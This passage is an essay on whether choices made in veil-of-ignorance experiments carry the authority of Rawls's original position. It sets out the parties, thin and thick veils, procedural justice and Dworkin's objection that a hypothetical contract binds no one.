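# Whether choices made in veil-of-ignorance experiments carry the authority of Rawls's original position

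## Rawls's original position and the experiments modelled on it

The original position is an imagined situation in which people choose principles of justice for their society without knowing what place in it they will occupy. The American philosopher John Rawls built his account of social justice around it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He called this restriction on their knowledge the "veil of ignorance". Its purpose is to stop anyone from tailoring the principles to suit himself. In Rawls's example, a man who knew he was rich might find it rational to propose that taxes for welfare count as unjust, and a man who knew he was poor would most likely propose the opposite. Without that knowledge, neither has a reason to make his proposal.

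Rawls described the original position as purely hypothetical, but since the 1980s researchers have staged something like it in the laboratory. They ask people to choose a rule for dividing money before anyone knows who will get which share, and record the choice. In *Choosing Justice*, the book on the best-known of these experiments, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) argued for moving ethical theorizing "out of the armchair and into the laboratory". If they are right, a philosopher who wants to know what justice requires could learn part of the answer by watching what people choose. This approach depends on the inference from "people chose this principle behind a veil" to "this principle is just".

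### The parties and what they know

Rawls calls the choosers in his theory "parties". The revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999) describes them as "theoretically defined individuals", and they have only the beliefs and motives that the theory gives them. A party is rational in roughly the economist's sense, in that she ranks her options consistently and takes effective means to her ends. She tries to do as well as she can for herself, takes no interest in how the other parties fare, and feels no envy, so she would not accept a loss merely because others would lose too. She is indifferent to others only in making this choice, and may have a family, friends and causes in her wider life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls increasingly described the parties as trustees, each acting for a citizen whose interests she may not give away.

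Behind the veil, a person in the original position does not know her class, wealth, race or gender, or how clever or strong she is. She does not know her conception of the good, meaning what she wants from life and what she believes about religion and morals. She does not know her temperament, including whether she dislikes taking risks. She also does not know which generation she belongs to, or how rich or developed her society is. She does have general knowledge of economics, politics and human psychology, and she knows that goods are scarce enough for people to make competing claims on them.

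The parties in the original position do not know what they want in life, so Rawls has them compare principles by the primary goods they would receive. These are things a person can use whatever her plans turn out to be: rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect. Each party assumes that she would rather have more of these goods than less, which is enough for her to rank the principles on offer.

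The parties must reach a unanimous and permanent agreement, and each can rely on the others to keep it. Unanimity is easy to reach because they all have the same information and reason in the same way, so an argument that convinces one of them convinces the rest. Rawls allows that the agreement can be viewed from the standpoint of a single party picked at random. There is no bargaining in the usual sense, because a party who held out for better terms would not know which terms were better for her.

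### What the parties choose between

Rawls has the parties choose from a short list of principles, drawn mostly from the history of moral philosophy. He concedes that this is unsatisfactory, since a different list would generally need a different argument. The list includes several forms of utilitarianism, the family of views on which the best arrangement is the one that produces the most well-being. It also includes Rawls's own two principles, which he argues the parties would prefer.

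His first principle gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as the vote, freedom of speech and conscience, and protection from arbitrary arrest. The second permits inequalities, for example in income or authority, only if the better positions are open to all under fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities benefit those who have least. The first principle has strict priority, so no economic gain can justify reducing the basic liberties.

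The last part of the second principle is the one that experimenters took up. It and its two main rivals in the laboratory can be put in a sentence each:

- **The difference principle:** inequalities are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off.
- **The average principle:** the best arrangement is the one with the highest average, whether of income or of utility (a measure of how well off people are by their own preferences).
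- **The floor-constraint principle:** society should maximize average income after guaranteeing everyone a stated minimum.

To see how they differ, suppose a society has five income classes of equal size and must pick one of three economic schemes.

| Scheme | Incomes from poorest to richest class (thousands of dollars) | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 20, 30, 45, 100 | 40 | 5 |
| B | 12, 20, 30, 40, 78 | 36 | 12 |
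| C | 15, 18, 22, 27, 33 | 23 | 15 |

The average principle selects A. The difference principle, which experimenters phrase as "maximize the lowest income", selects C, even though moving from B to C raises the poorest class by only $3,000 and costs the richest $45,000. With a floor of $10,000, the floor-constraint principle rules out A and selects B. But a floor of $4,000 would allow A, and a floor of $14,000 would leave only C. Agreeing on the floor-constraint principle therefore settles rather little until people also agree on the floor.

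The floor-constraint principle predates the experiments. Rawls's list includes average utility "subject to a constraint", one version of which is a guaranteed social minimum. There it replaces only his second principle and leaves the equal liberties in place. The laboratory version of the difference principle is also narrower than the original. Rawls's principle compares the life prospects of typical members of social classes, counted in primary goods, under institutions that already secure liberty and opportunity. He thought it a mistake to treat social justice as a question of how to divide a given stock of things among particular people. A table of incomes isolates one strand of the theory, which makes that strand easy to test but limits what the results can show about the rest.

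### Thin and thick veils

Before Rawls, the economist John Harsanyi had described a similar use of ignorance in 1953 and derived the average principle from it. He and Rawls disagree partly over how much the veil hides.

A thin veil hides only the chooser's own position. She knows what the positions are and how likely she is to land in each. In the example above she has one chance in five of each income, so her expected income under scheme A is the average, (5 + 20 + 30 + 45 + 100) / 5 = 40, in thousands of dollars. More generally, if there are *n* people with levels of well-being *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, and she has an equal chance of being any one of them, her expected well-being is (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*. Someone who cares only about her expected result will therefore want the highest average. If the figures are incomes and she dislikes risk, she may well accept a lower average in exchange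 for a better worst case, which makes scheme B more attractive.

A thick veil also hides the probabilities and the particular facts about the society. The chooser can then make the calculation only by treating all positions as equally likely, merely because she has no information either way. Rawls holds that the parties would not base such an important decision on that assumption, and this is one of his reasons for thinking that they would focus on the worst position. He also had a moral reason for the thick veil. A chooser who knows what people in her society want will build those desires into her principles, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they may include racial prejudices produced by an unjust society.

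### The laboratory version

The experiments use a veil much closer to the thin kind. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026), which repeats Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with AI agents in place of people, summarizes the original design. Participants did not know which income class they would be in. They had to reach a consensus on a principle of distributive justice, which would then determine their payoff in a hypothetical society. Groups favoured the floor-constraint principle. Such participants know who they are, what they believe and what sort of country they live in. They are missing only one fact, their income class, and they learn it soon afterwards.

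Harsanyi and Rawls each asked what people would choose in ignorance of their own share, and came to different conclusions. Frohlich and Oppenheimer blamed the method, which is why they wanted to study real people. They argued that a philosopher working alone has to guess how a discussion among people with different lives and values would end, and that this may be more than one person can manage. The objection is fair if the answer depends on bargaining within a group. It has less force against Rawls, because his parties have nothing to bargain over and any one of them could choose for all.

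### Binding, constituting and evidencing

A laboratory group's choice of a principle has authority if it gives people, including those who took no part, a reason to accept that principle. It might do so in any of three ways. The choice might bind someone as an agreement, like a promise or a contract. It might make the principle just, so that the principle's justice consists in being chosen through this procedure (the constitutive claim). Or it might be evidence that the principle is just on other grounds, as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever (the evidential claim).

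The constitutive claim fits most naturally with constructivism. A constructivist about justice holds that principles are correct because a suitable procedure of choice or reasoning yields them, not because they match moral facts that exist independently of any procedure. Rawls writes in this spirit when he says that the original position is meant to be a fair procedure "so that any principles agreed to will be just". No constructivist thinks that every procedure with a veil creates justice, so each needs to explain which procedures are suitable.

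The three ways are easy to confuse because they often occur together in ordinary life. A familiar way of sharing a cake helps to separate them. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that she will cut the cake and he will choose a piece. If her knife slips and he takes the larger piece, she has no complaint against him, because she agreed to the method. Their agreement binds her, but not their cousin, who also wanted cake and was absent when they agreed.

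An aunt wonders whether the two pieces are equal, but nobody has measured them. Once she hears that Ana cut the cake knowing that Ben would choose first, she has good reason to think they are close to equal, since Ana stood to lose by cutting unevenly. The aunt was not part of any agreement and owes nothing under it, yet this evidence is as good for her as it is for the children. It can also mislead her, because Ana may have been careless, or Ben may have taken the smaller piece out of politeness. According to *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, each person is guaranteed at least half the cake "by her own estimation", and people's estimates can be wrong.

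Cutting and choosing cannot make equal shares the fair ones. Rawls uses the cake to illustrate perfect procedural justice, in which the standard for the right result is set before the procedure begins and the procedure is sure to meet it. Here the standard is equal division. If that is the wrong standard, perhaps because Ben baked the cake or because Ana has had no lunch, the method still produces two halves, and nothing in the procedure would reveal the mistake.

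Some procedures do make their results fair. Suppose one cherry is left over and the children toss a coin for it. Before the toss, there was no fact about who should get the cherry, so the result is not evidence of one. If Ben wins, it is fair for him to have the cherry only because he won the toss. Rawls calls this pure procedural justice and illustrates it with a series of fair bets. He adds that such a procedure has to be carried out. Ben cannot justify eating the cherry by saying that he would have had an even chance of winning a toss.

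An agreement can also be binding without making its terms fair. If Ana had promised Ben three-quarters of the cake to avoid a quarrel, she might have to keep her promise, but that would not make the split any fairer.

The same distinction applies when a group of five participants settles on the floor-constraint principle with a floor of $10,000. As an agreement, their choice binds the five of them and governs how the experimenter pays them, but it does not bind a taxpayer elsewhere, who has promised nothing. As evidence, it could bear on what is just for her too, because evidence does not need her consent. Someone would first have to show that people in the participants' position tend to choose what is just, and even then she could set other evidence against it. If the choice itself made the principle just, the principle would apply to everyone and no other evidence could count against it,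 but the laboratory would then have to be a suitable procedure for making principles just. Frohlich and Oppenheimer mostly treat the choices as evidence, writing of techniques for "discovering what is fair". Rawls's claim that a fair procedure makes its principles just concerns the original position, whose parties know neither their own convictions nor the odds, while the five participants know both.

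## How Rawls draws principles from a choice that nobody makes

Rawls asks why anyone should take an interest in the principles this agreement would produce if nobody ever enters into it. He answers that the conditions he built into the original position are ones "that we do in fact accept", and that philosophical reflection may persuade people who do not yet accept them.

A teacher can use the same reasoning when marking. Suppose she gives an essay an A, then suspects she was generous because she likes the student. She asks herself what mark she would have given with the name covered, and decides on a B. Although nobody covered the name, she has a reason to change the mark, because she already believes that a student's name should make no difference to it and has now worked out what that belief requires. A teacher who thought favourites deserved better marks could do the same exercise and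 have no reason to change the mark.

Rawls uses the imagined agreement to find out which institutions are just. He does not claim that the agreement obligates anyone. In his theory, people have a natural duty to support just institutions, whether or not they have consented to them. This matters for the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical contract binds no one.

### From shared conditions to principles

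The argument has four steps:

1. People accept certain limits on what may count as an argument about justice.
2. Rawls describes a choice in which only arguments within those limits are any use to the choosers.
3. He works out which principles such choosers would pick.
4. He compares those principles with the judgments about justice that people hold most firmly, and adjusts one or the other where they clash.

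Rawls wants the limits to be modest ones that nearly everyone accepts. Natural talent and social background should not give anyone an advantage in choosing principles. Nobody should be able to shape a principle to fit his own case. Everyone should have the same right to make proposals and give reasons, because everyone can have aims in life and a sense of justice. Rawls grants that some of these conditions may look trivial individually, but he thinks that together they rule out a good deal. Ideally they would leave only one set of principles, but he would be satisfied if they ranked the main traditional views.

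Some of the conditions are harder to accept than others. Many people who agree that the rich should not write tax principles for the rich would hesitate to set aside their religion as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics have complained that Rawls leaves out relevant considerations, such as benevolence and the parties' knowledge of their final ends, and includes some that have no place in moral justification. Anyone with good reason to reject a condition can also reject the principles that depend on it.

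The third step is the parties' own reasoning. Rawls's best-known argument at this step relies on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is better than that of any other. It is usually a poor rule. Suppose one bet pays either nothing or $100, and another pays either one cent or $1. Someone following maximin would take the second bet because it guarantees a cent. But the second bet would be the right choice for someone who needed that cent to stay alive.

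Rawls thinks the parties are in something like her situation. They have little or no basis for estimating probabilities, and they cannot choose again. His two principles guarantee them a result they can live with, so they have little to gain by gambling for more. Under the principle of utility, they might end up with something they could not accept, such as losing the freedom to practise their religion because the loss made other people happier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Rawls later said the lack of probabilities was the least important of these considerations. This weakens Harsanyi's reply that the parties should treat every position as equally likely, since they might refuse the gamble even if they knew the odds.

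Rawls's argument from maximin works best against principles that guarantee people nothing. It has much less force against a floor-constraint principle that keeps the equal liberties, because a high enough floor also rules out the outcomes no one could accept, which removes the reason for using maximin. Rawls gives his main argument for the difference principle separately. So a laboratory group that prefers a floor to the difference principle does not contradict his argument from maximin.

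Rawls hoped that the whole derivation could one day be deductive, "a kind of moral geometry". He wanted to show that his principles were the only choice consistent with the full description of the parties' situation, and he says explicitly that he does not put forward their acceptance of the principles as a psychological law or a probability. If he had deduced the principles this way, asking people what they would choose would be as irrelevant as taking a vote on Pythagoras's theorem. But he admits that his actual reasoning falls far short of this ideal and is "highly intuitive throughout".

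### Checking the principles against judgments

Rawls tests the principles the parties choose against judgments about justice that seem to him secure, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. People have considered these questions carefully, and their answers do not seem to come from self-interest. They are much less sure how a society should distribute wealth and authority, so they may look to a theory for guidance on that.

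When the chosen principles conflict with a firm judgment, a person may decide that she described the original position badly and change the description, or she may decide that her judgment was wrong. She keeps revising both until the conditions seem reasonable and the principles fit the judgments she still holds. Rawls calls this state reflective equilibrium. A new case or argument can upset it.

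Rawls adjusts the original position when he discusses saving for future generations. The parties know that they all belong to the same generation, though not which one. Even behind the veil, they could therefore agree to save nothing, because their choice cannot change whether earlier generations saved. Rawls considers this result unacceptable, so he changes what the parties care about and adds a further constraint to ensure that they choose to save.

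This may look like rigging the procedure, and Rawls says openly, "We want to define the original position so that we get the desired solution." He also conjectures that for every traditional conception of justice, including utilitarianism, some version of the initial situation would produce it. Rawls's defence is that people must find the conditions of his version reasonable, and its principles must also match their considered judgments. This is convincing for a condition such as the ban on tailoring principles to one's own case, which people would accept before they knew which principles it would produce. But a condition added only because it produces the right answer about saving cannot count as separate support for that answer.

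### Pure procedural justice and the three standpoints

Checking the principles against prior judgments seems hard to reconcile with Rawls's claim that the original position is a case of pure procedural justice, in which the procedure alone determines the right result. When a fair coin toss decides a winner, for example, nobody checks the result against a prior judgment about who should have won.

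Rawls removes much of the difficulty in *Political Liberalism* (1993) by distinguishing three standpoints. Samuel Freeman sets them out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Topics on the Original Position*. The first is that of the parties, who care only about securing primary goods and related interests for the people they represent. The second is that of the citizens of a well-ordered society, an ideal society whose members all accept and comply with the same principles of justice. Unlike the parties when they choose, these citizens act from a sense of justice. The third is "that of you and me", actual people deciding whether to accept the theory.

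From the parties' standpoint, the choice is a matter of pure procedural justice. There is no answer fixed in advance for them to find, and they have no principle of justice by which to judge their choice. Comparing the chosen principles with considered judgments is left to you and me, who designed the procedure and can redesign it. A participant in an experiment is one of us, but for an hour or so an experimenter withholds one fact from her and asks her to do part of the parties' job, so she does not fit neatly into any of the three standpoints.

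Rawls insists that a procedure like the coin toss makes its result fair only if people carry it out, yet nobody carries out the original position. A coin toss has no result until someone tosses the coin, but Rawls treats the parties' choice more like a sum, which has an answer before anyone adds it up. He explains that saying the parties would choose a principle means that deliberation under certain restrictions would reach a certain conclusion. Anyone can deliberate under those restrictions at any time.

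Rawls also doesn't think that agreement alone makes a result fair. When people each do the best they can for themselves given what the others are doing, the result may be stable, but a balance of hatred and hostility can be stable too. An economist explains prices by describing the forces actually at work in a market, whereas Rawls builds his starting point from conditions he thinks it reasonable to impose, and those conditions are what make the principles fair. On his view, then, five participants who all settle on the same floor have shown very little until someone examines the conditions under which they settled.

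### Kantian and political constructivism

Rawls made stronger claims for the procedure in some periods than in others. *A Theory of Justice* already contains what he called a Kantian interpretation. Reath (2015), in *The “Kantian roots” of the original position*, quotes his suggestion that the original position is "a procedural interpretation of Kant's conception of autonomy and the categorical imperative". The categorical imperative is Kant's test of whether a person could will the rule behind her action as a law for everyone. Autonomy, as Rawls reads Kant, means acting on principles that she would choose as a free and equal rational being. The veil helps because it prevents the parties from choosing principles based on their wealth, talents or the society they happen to live in.

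In *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory*, Rawls (1980) set out to make these roots clearer. He now started from an ideal of the person as free and equal, with two "moral powers": the capacity to form and pursue a view of what makes life good, and the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. Each feature of the original position represents part of this ideal, or of the ideal of a well-ordered society. The thick veil, for example, represents equality by removing whatever sets one person apart from another.

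In the 1980 lectures, Rawls also argues that moral principles are correct because they follow from practical reasoning, meaning reasoning about what to do, when a suitable procedure represents all its relevant requirements. Henry Sidgwick and G. E. Moore, whom he called rational intuitionists, held instead that basic moral principles are true when they correspond to a moral order that exists before anyone reasons about it. Rawls's account has no such order for the principles to match. Perhaps for this reason, he calls his principles the "most reasonable" ones and never calls them true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

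Rawls soon became uneasy about resting a public theory of justice on a philosophy that many citizens reject. In *Justice As Fairness*, a 1985 essay, he argued that the public conception of justice should be "political, not metaphysical", and as independent as possible of controversial religious and philosophical doctrines. *Political Liberalism* develops this idea into political constructivism. In that book, he neither affirms nor denies that moral principles can be true, or that moral judgments are objective for everyone. He takes the ideal of free and equal citizens from the political culture of democratic societies. His principles are objective for reasonable people who already see themselves this way and want to cooperate on terms that others could accept.

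This claim is more modest than the one from 1971, when the principles were supposed to apply to people in all societies. The later argument is addressed to people who share a democratic ideal. It also relies more on facts about actual people, since what a political culture contains depends partly on what its members believe. Interpreters disagree about how far Rawls moved. Mac, in *Rawls's Political Liberalism*, describes a dispute between Rainer Forst, who thinks that practical reason alone still justifies the principles, and Burton Dreben, who thought Kant's talk of practical reason useless for understanding Rawls. Mac sides with Dreben and stresses the public justification of political principles. Even on that reading, justification depends on whether citizens can accept the principles when they know who they are and have heard the reasons, not on a choice made behind a veil.

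### One chooser in place of many

Rawls repeatedly warns against picturing the contract as a meeting. He says of the original position that "nothing resembling it need ever take place", and that it is not an assembly of everyone who will live or could live, which would be too strange to guide anyone's intuitions. In later work he calls the original position a "device of representation", because its features stand for judgments about which reasons are relevant to justice. The parties are "artificial persons" with a role in the device. Some object that real people could not choose without knowing their own values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls replies that no one is asking real people to do so.

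The parties have the same information and the same kind of aims, and they reason equally well. An argument that convinces one must therefore convince all, so a single party can stand in for everybody. Rawls imagines a referee who carries proposals between the parties, forbids coalitions and announces when they have agreed. He then dismisses the referee as superfluous, because the parties would all be thinking the same thing.

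Some critics conclude that nothing social is left in Rawls's contract. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records their objection that the original position is really "the rational choice of one representative person". This is awkward for Rawls because he faults utilitarians for extending a principle of choice suited to one person to a whole society, yet his own contract seems to end with one person choosing for everyone.

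The single party still has to take other people into account, even though the critics are right that nobody negotiates and no minds meet. She has to consider how each principle would affect every position, because she might occupy any of them. Everyone will know the principle she chooses and use it to settle their claims against one another. She must also be able to keep to it wherever she ends up, since Rawls does not allow the parties to make agreements they expect to break, so she cannot choose a principle that she would accept only in the hope of being lucky. Rawls uses the word "contract" to convey these requirements, and none of them depends on how many people are choosing.

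A more serious doubt is whether one party can stand in for the rest. The philosopher Margarita Levin points out in *The Problem of Knowledge in the Original Position* that a trait can affect people who do not know they have it. A gambler may not know how much he dislikes risk, yet his attitude influences his bets. If the parties merely do not know their own characters, a bold one and a timid one might hear the same argument and disagree. If they have no characters at all, Levin thinks they are stick figures, and it is hard to see why their decisions should interest us.

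Rawls can accept that his parties are stick figures. They matter because of the conditions they represent, much as the teacher's imagined self matters only because it does not know the student's name. Levin's gambler is harder to dismiss as an objection to Rawls's own reasoning. Rawls worked out the parties' choice himself, and since his derivation relies on intuition, his own attitude to risk may have influenced it without his noticing.

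If one chooser is enough, there may be no need for a chooser at all. In the eighteenth century David Hume argued that a social contract adds nothing to the reasons people have for entering into it, and critics have said the same of Rawls's agreement. Freeman replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy by comparing the agreement to the rules of inference in a formal proof. The axioms supply the reasons for a theorem, but the rules are still needed to derive it. Similarly, the agreement connects the conditions of the original position to the principles. This is a good defence of the original position as a method of reasoning, but it gives no special standing to an act of choosing, because a rule of inference works equally well whoever applies it. Rawls himself says that once the principles are in hand "we can simply forget about the conception of original position".

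The philosopher T. M. Scanlon would do without the parties to the original position. He thinks their self-interested choice distracts from the real justification, which is that people with a sense of justice could reasonably accept the principles in a well-ordered society. Rawls answers that people who know all about themselves would agree unanimously in only a few obvious cases, so he needs the veil to get a definite result. Both, though, base the justification on reasons that people could accept rather than on a record of what anyone chose.

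### What actual choosers could add

If the original position gets its authority from its conditions and the reasoning from them, actual choosers may be unnecessary. A laboratory group may be right to pick the floor-constraint principle, but its agreement does not make the principle right, any more than pupils make an answer to a sum correct by agreeing on it. Rawls requires that it make no difference who takes up the parties' viewpoint or when. If groups in different countries chose differently, he could reasonably conclude that some of them had not taken up that viewpoint.

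Participants might still help check the reasoning. The teacher who settled on a B could ask a colleague to mark the essay with the name covered. If he gives it a C, she may still be right, since he may have missed the essay's point, but she would be wise to read it again. Rawls's argument leaves the most room for this kind of check where it depends on intuition, as in the judgment that the parties should not gamble. The check is useful only to the extent that participants reason under the restrictions he describes.

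Experiments could also supply the parties with facts. The parties know the laws of human psychology, and they count it against a principle if people who grew up under it would not come to support it. Research on whether people support a principle once they live with its results would therefore give the parties relevant information, and researchers would not need to put anyone behind a veil to do it.

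If the authority came from the act of choosing, actual choosers would be needed. Rawls's parties could not provide it, because they have never chosen anything. The experimenters could not rely on Rawls for their justification, because he locates the authority elsewhere. They would have to explain for themselves why a choice by five participants gives a reason to people who did not take part.

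## Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical contract binds no one

Many of Rawls's early critics thought that only cautious people, and not natural gamblers, would choose his two principles in the original position. Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), thought this criticism mistaken but set it aside. He argued that even if the parties were certain to choose the two principles, it would still be unclear why actual people should judge their institutions by them.

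### What an actual agreement adds

An actual agreement is in itself a strong reason for holding people to it. If the members of a group agree in advance on a way of settling disputes, their agreement is a strong argument for settling them that way later, whatever led each member to agree. This is true even for a member who misjudged her own interests.

Dworkin argues that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all", not a weaker form of an actual one. The reasons a person would have had for accepting a rule, if asked, may also be good reasons for applying it to her now, but the fact that she would have accepted it adds nothing to those reasons.

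His main example is a game of poker. Halfway through a hand, two players find that the deck is one card short. One suggests throwing the hand in, but the other refuses because he knows he is going to win and wants the money in the pot. The first player might say, truthfully, that the other would have agreed to throw in such a hand if the question had come up before the deal. Dworkin takes this as a roundabout way of saying that the solution is so fair and sensible that only someone with a stake in the present hand would object to it. If the winning player could show that it was not fair, he would have nothing left to answer, because he never made an agreement that he could be accused of breaking.

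Sometimes a hypothetical agreement is not even evidence that a rule is fair. Suppose the player would have accepted the rule only because the other player insisted on it and he badly wanted a game. He can admit this and add that he is lucky nobody raised the matter. If he had actually agreed for that reason, the agreement would have bound him, because setting terms for a game is not unfair. But he did not agree, and what he would have accepted to get a game has no bearing on who should have the pot.

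In another example, the owner of a painting does not know its value on Monday and would sell it for $100, but luckily for him nobody makes an offer. On Tuesday he discovers that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that he would have accepted that price on Monday.

Dworkin accepts that hypothetical consent matters in some cases. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think that he would consent to a blood transfusion, this helps to justify giving him one, even if he later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns it. The man lost nothing by not being asked, because he would have agreed at the time when the doctor had to decide. The owner of the painting would have agreed on Monday, but the court proposes to hold him to it on Wednesday, when he knows more and refuses.

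Rawls's argument looks more like the case of the painting. It applies principles to people who know their talents and place in society, and who may reject those principles, on the ground that they would have accepted them without that knowledge.

### Antecedent and actual interest

A defender of Rawls might argue, without appealing to agreement, that the principles are fair because they are in everyone's interest. Dworkin answers by distinguishing two kinds of interest. A bet is in someone's antecedent interest if it offers her the best odds given what she knows when she makes it, even if her horse then loses. It is in her actual interest to bet on the horse that wins, even if the bet seemed unwise beforehand.

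Rawls's principles cannot be in everyone's actual interest. When the veil lifts, some people will find they would have been better off under another principle, such as the average principle. In the example of the three economic schemes, the richest class would do far better under scheme A than under scheme C, which the difference principle selects. The original position therefore shows at most that the principles are in everyone's antecedent interest.

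However, antecedent interest changes with knowledge. Suppose a woman has a ticket on a longshot. Before the race, it might be in her antecedent interest to sell it for twice what she paid, but that does not entitle someone to take it from her at that price when the horse is about to win. Similarly, a member of the richest class can admit that C would have been her best choice before she knew her class, and still ask why she should accept it now.

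A defender of Rawls can answer that the veil hides only information that nobody ought to use in choosing principles of justice. The rich woman has learned which class she belongs to, but on this view that knowledge should not count, so for purposes of justice her antecedent interest is the same as it was before she learned it.

Dworkin replies that this would be a good defence of a different argument. Rawls could have let his choosers know their talents and tastes, and forbidden obviously unfair principles, such as those that give special advantages to named individuals. If it were then in everyone's interest to settle on the two principles, that would count in favour of the principles, since actual people have the same knowledge and interests as those choosers. But Rawls's choosers do not know their talents, so it is rational for them to play safe. Some actual people know their talents and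 might prefer principles that let them take advantage of those talents.

This leads to a dilemma over the less cautious principles that the talented might prefer:

- If these principles are obviously unfair, Rawls can exclude them for that reason at the start. His case is then complete before anyone chooses, and the original position is idle.
- If they are not obviously unfair, the veil does more than exclude unfair proposals. It alters the choosers' interests, so their choice does not show what is in the interest of people who know who they are.

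The dilemma is a serious problem for the claim that the principles are fair because they serve everyone's interests. It is less damaging to the argument from shared conditions, because unfairness is not always obvious. The teacher who imagined the name covered still had to work out that the essay deserved a B, and the original position could reveal an unfairness that nobody had noticed at the start. It would then have a use, but its authority would depend entirely on whether its conditions are fair, and the parties' self-interest would be only a means of reasoning from those conditions.

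### A halfway point in a deeper theory

Dworkin reached a similar conclusion. He first considered whether reflective equilibrium could justify using the original position, and could not see how. If the two principles already fit people's considered judgments, an imagined choice of those principles seems to add nothing to the fit. Yet he and many other readers found the original position persuasive, and he wanted to know why. He suggested that it is a "halfway point" in a larger argument, which starts from a deeper theory that explains why the conditions of the choice are the right ones and then moves through the original position to the principles.

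To find the deeper theory, Dworkin compared two models of moral reasoning. On the natural model, people treat their moral convictions as observations and use them to discover principles that exist independently of anyone, as a naturalist reconstructs an animal from fragments of its bones. On the constructive model, a person is like a sculptor who finds a pile of bones and carves the animal that fits them best, without having to believe that such an animal ever lived. Dworkin compared this with a judge deciding whether there is a legal right to privacy. The judge looks for principles that would justify the earlier decisions and settle the new case, without supposing that those decisions were observations of a moral reality.

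The models differ on what to do when convictions conflict. Suppose an official thinks it unjust to punish attempted murder as severely as murder, but also thinks that guilt depends only on what a person intended. On the natural model he may keep both convictions and hope that someone will one day reconcile them, as an astronomer keeps two sound observations that no theory yet explains. On the constructive model he has to give one up. It is unfair for officials to use their power over other people except on principles they can state publicly and apply consistently. Otherwise an appeal to intuition might hide prejudice or self-interest.

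Dworkin argues that reflective equilibrium makes sense only on the constructive model. The method lets people discard a conviction that does not fit their principles, even if the conviction seems as sound to them as ever. If convictions were observations, this would be falsifying evidence, like a naturalist rubbing out footprints that did not suit his theory. Rawls also compares only a short list of principles, and groups with different convictions could reach different results. Both points would count against a theory meant to describe moral reality, but not against the best programme that a community can construct for now.

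The argument about footprints is too quick, because someone who believes in moral reality may reasonably give up the less certain of two contradictory observations before she can explain what went wrong with it. Dworkin is more convincing when he says that officials owe the public consistent reasons, since that holds whether or not there is a moral reality to observe. His constructive model is therefore more modest than constructivism, which is a claim about what makes principles correct. The model tells people how to reason responsibly from their convictions, without asserting or denying that those convictions are objectively true.

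Dworkin's next clue is the contract itself, which gives each person a veto because there is no agreement until she accepts the terms. He argues that under a theory based on a goal, such as raising average welfare, there would be no reason to let one person block an arrangement that raises it. Under a theory based on duties, there would be no reason to work out people's duties by asking what suits them. The veto does make sense if individuals have rights to protect certain interests, so he concludes that the deeper theory is based on rights.

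Dworkin argues that the right underlying the original position cannot be a right to some particular good, such as security of life, because the parties do not know what they value most. It also cannot be a right to liberty, since Rawls presents the basic liberties as something the parties choose to protect. Dworkin settles on a more abstract right, which he calls the right to equal concern and respect in the design of political institutions. The veil enforces this right by preventing people from favouring their own class or ideals, even unconsciously. The parties do not choose it, because they have it before they enter the original position.

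The right to equal concern and respect is too abstract to settle much without further argument. A supporter of the average principle, for example, could say that the principle shows everyone equal concern by giving each person's welfare the same weight. Dworkin sees the original position as a way of testing such claims against one another.

Rawls did not accept this reading. Santos (2025) reports in *A crítica de Ronald Dworkin ao construtivismo político de John Rawls* that Rawls credited Dworkin with being the first to suggest that his theory was constructivist, but said that Dworkin meant something different by it. Rawls described himself instead as working out several intuitive ideas together, among them that citizens are free and equal and that society is a fair system of cooperation. According to Santos, Dworkin moved further from Rawls in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), where he argued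 that a tradition such as liberal democracy can be interpreted in competing ways, and that choosing between them requires a moral theory one believes to be true. Both men thought that the parties' choice depends on something more basic, but they disagreed about what that is.

### Replies that give up the binding force

Rawls never said that the imagined agreement binds anyone, so his defenders can accept that a hypothetical contract creates no obligations. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Freeman replies that the original position imposes no new obligations. He argues that if it correctly represents convictions people already hold, they are committed to the resulting principles whether or not they agree to them, and would fail to live up to their own beliefs if they refused.

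This is a different kind of commitment from the one a contract creates. A person whose beliefs lead to an unwelcome conclusion can reconsider them, but she cannot get out of a contract with unwelcome consequences by deciding that she should not have signed it. Freeman's reply therefore has no force for someone who, on reflection, rejects the conditions of the choice.

Engelmann (2010), in *The Original Position Revisited*, explains why people might have to follow just principles they never agreed to. A man who kills someone's dog cannot excuse himself by saying that he never promised not to be cruel, because the duty never depended on a promise. A bystander who lets a swimmer drown cannot excuse himself by saying that he never promised to save her. Likewise, someone who spends a day picking mushrooms with another person and then hands over a tenth of the harvest cannot answer a complaint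 by saying that he never promised to be just.

Rawls's natural duty of justice, the duty to support just institutions, works in the same way. It holds whatever justice turns out to demand, and the original position helps people find out what that is. Rawls also says that the parties would choose this duty, which may look like using one imagined agreement to support another. Engelmann answers that the parties only select which duties people should follow and do not make them duties.

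This explains how principles can bind people who never agreed to them, but only if the principles are just. Someone who doubts that the difference principle is just can accept the duty and still ask how the parties' choice bears on whether the principle is just. Engelmann and Dworkin disagree less on that question than they seem to. Engelmann rejects the idea of a deeper theory because he thinks Rawls starts from convictions shared "here and now", not from metaphysical foundations. But Dworkin says that his natural right is not a metaphysically ambitious assumption on the constructive model, and he accepts that Rawls may be addressing a community that already shares the relevant ideas.

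### Justifying a principle without binding anyone

The philosopher Cynthia Stark thinks that defenders of hypothetical consent can claim more than this, though she agrees in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (2000) that such consent creates no debts. Suppose a man weeds a woman's garden without asking, then demands $25 because she would have agreed to pay that much. Even if she would have agreed, he has no right to the money.

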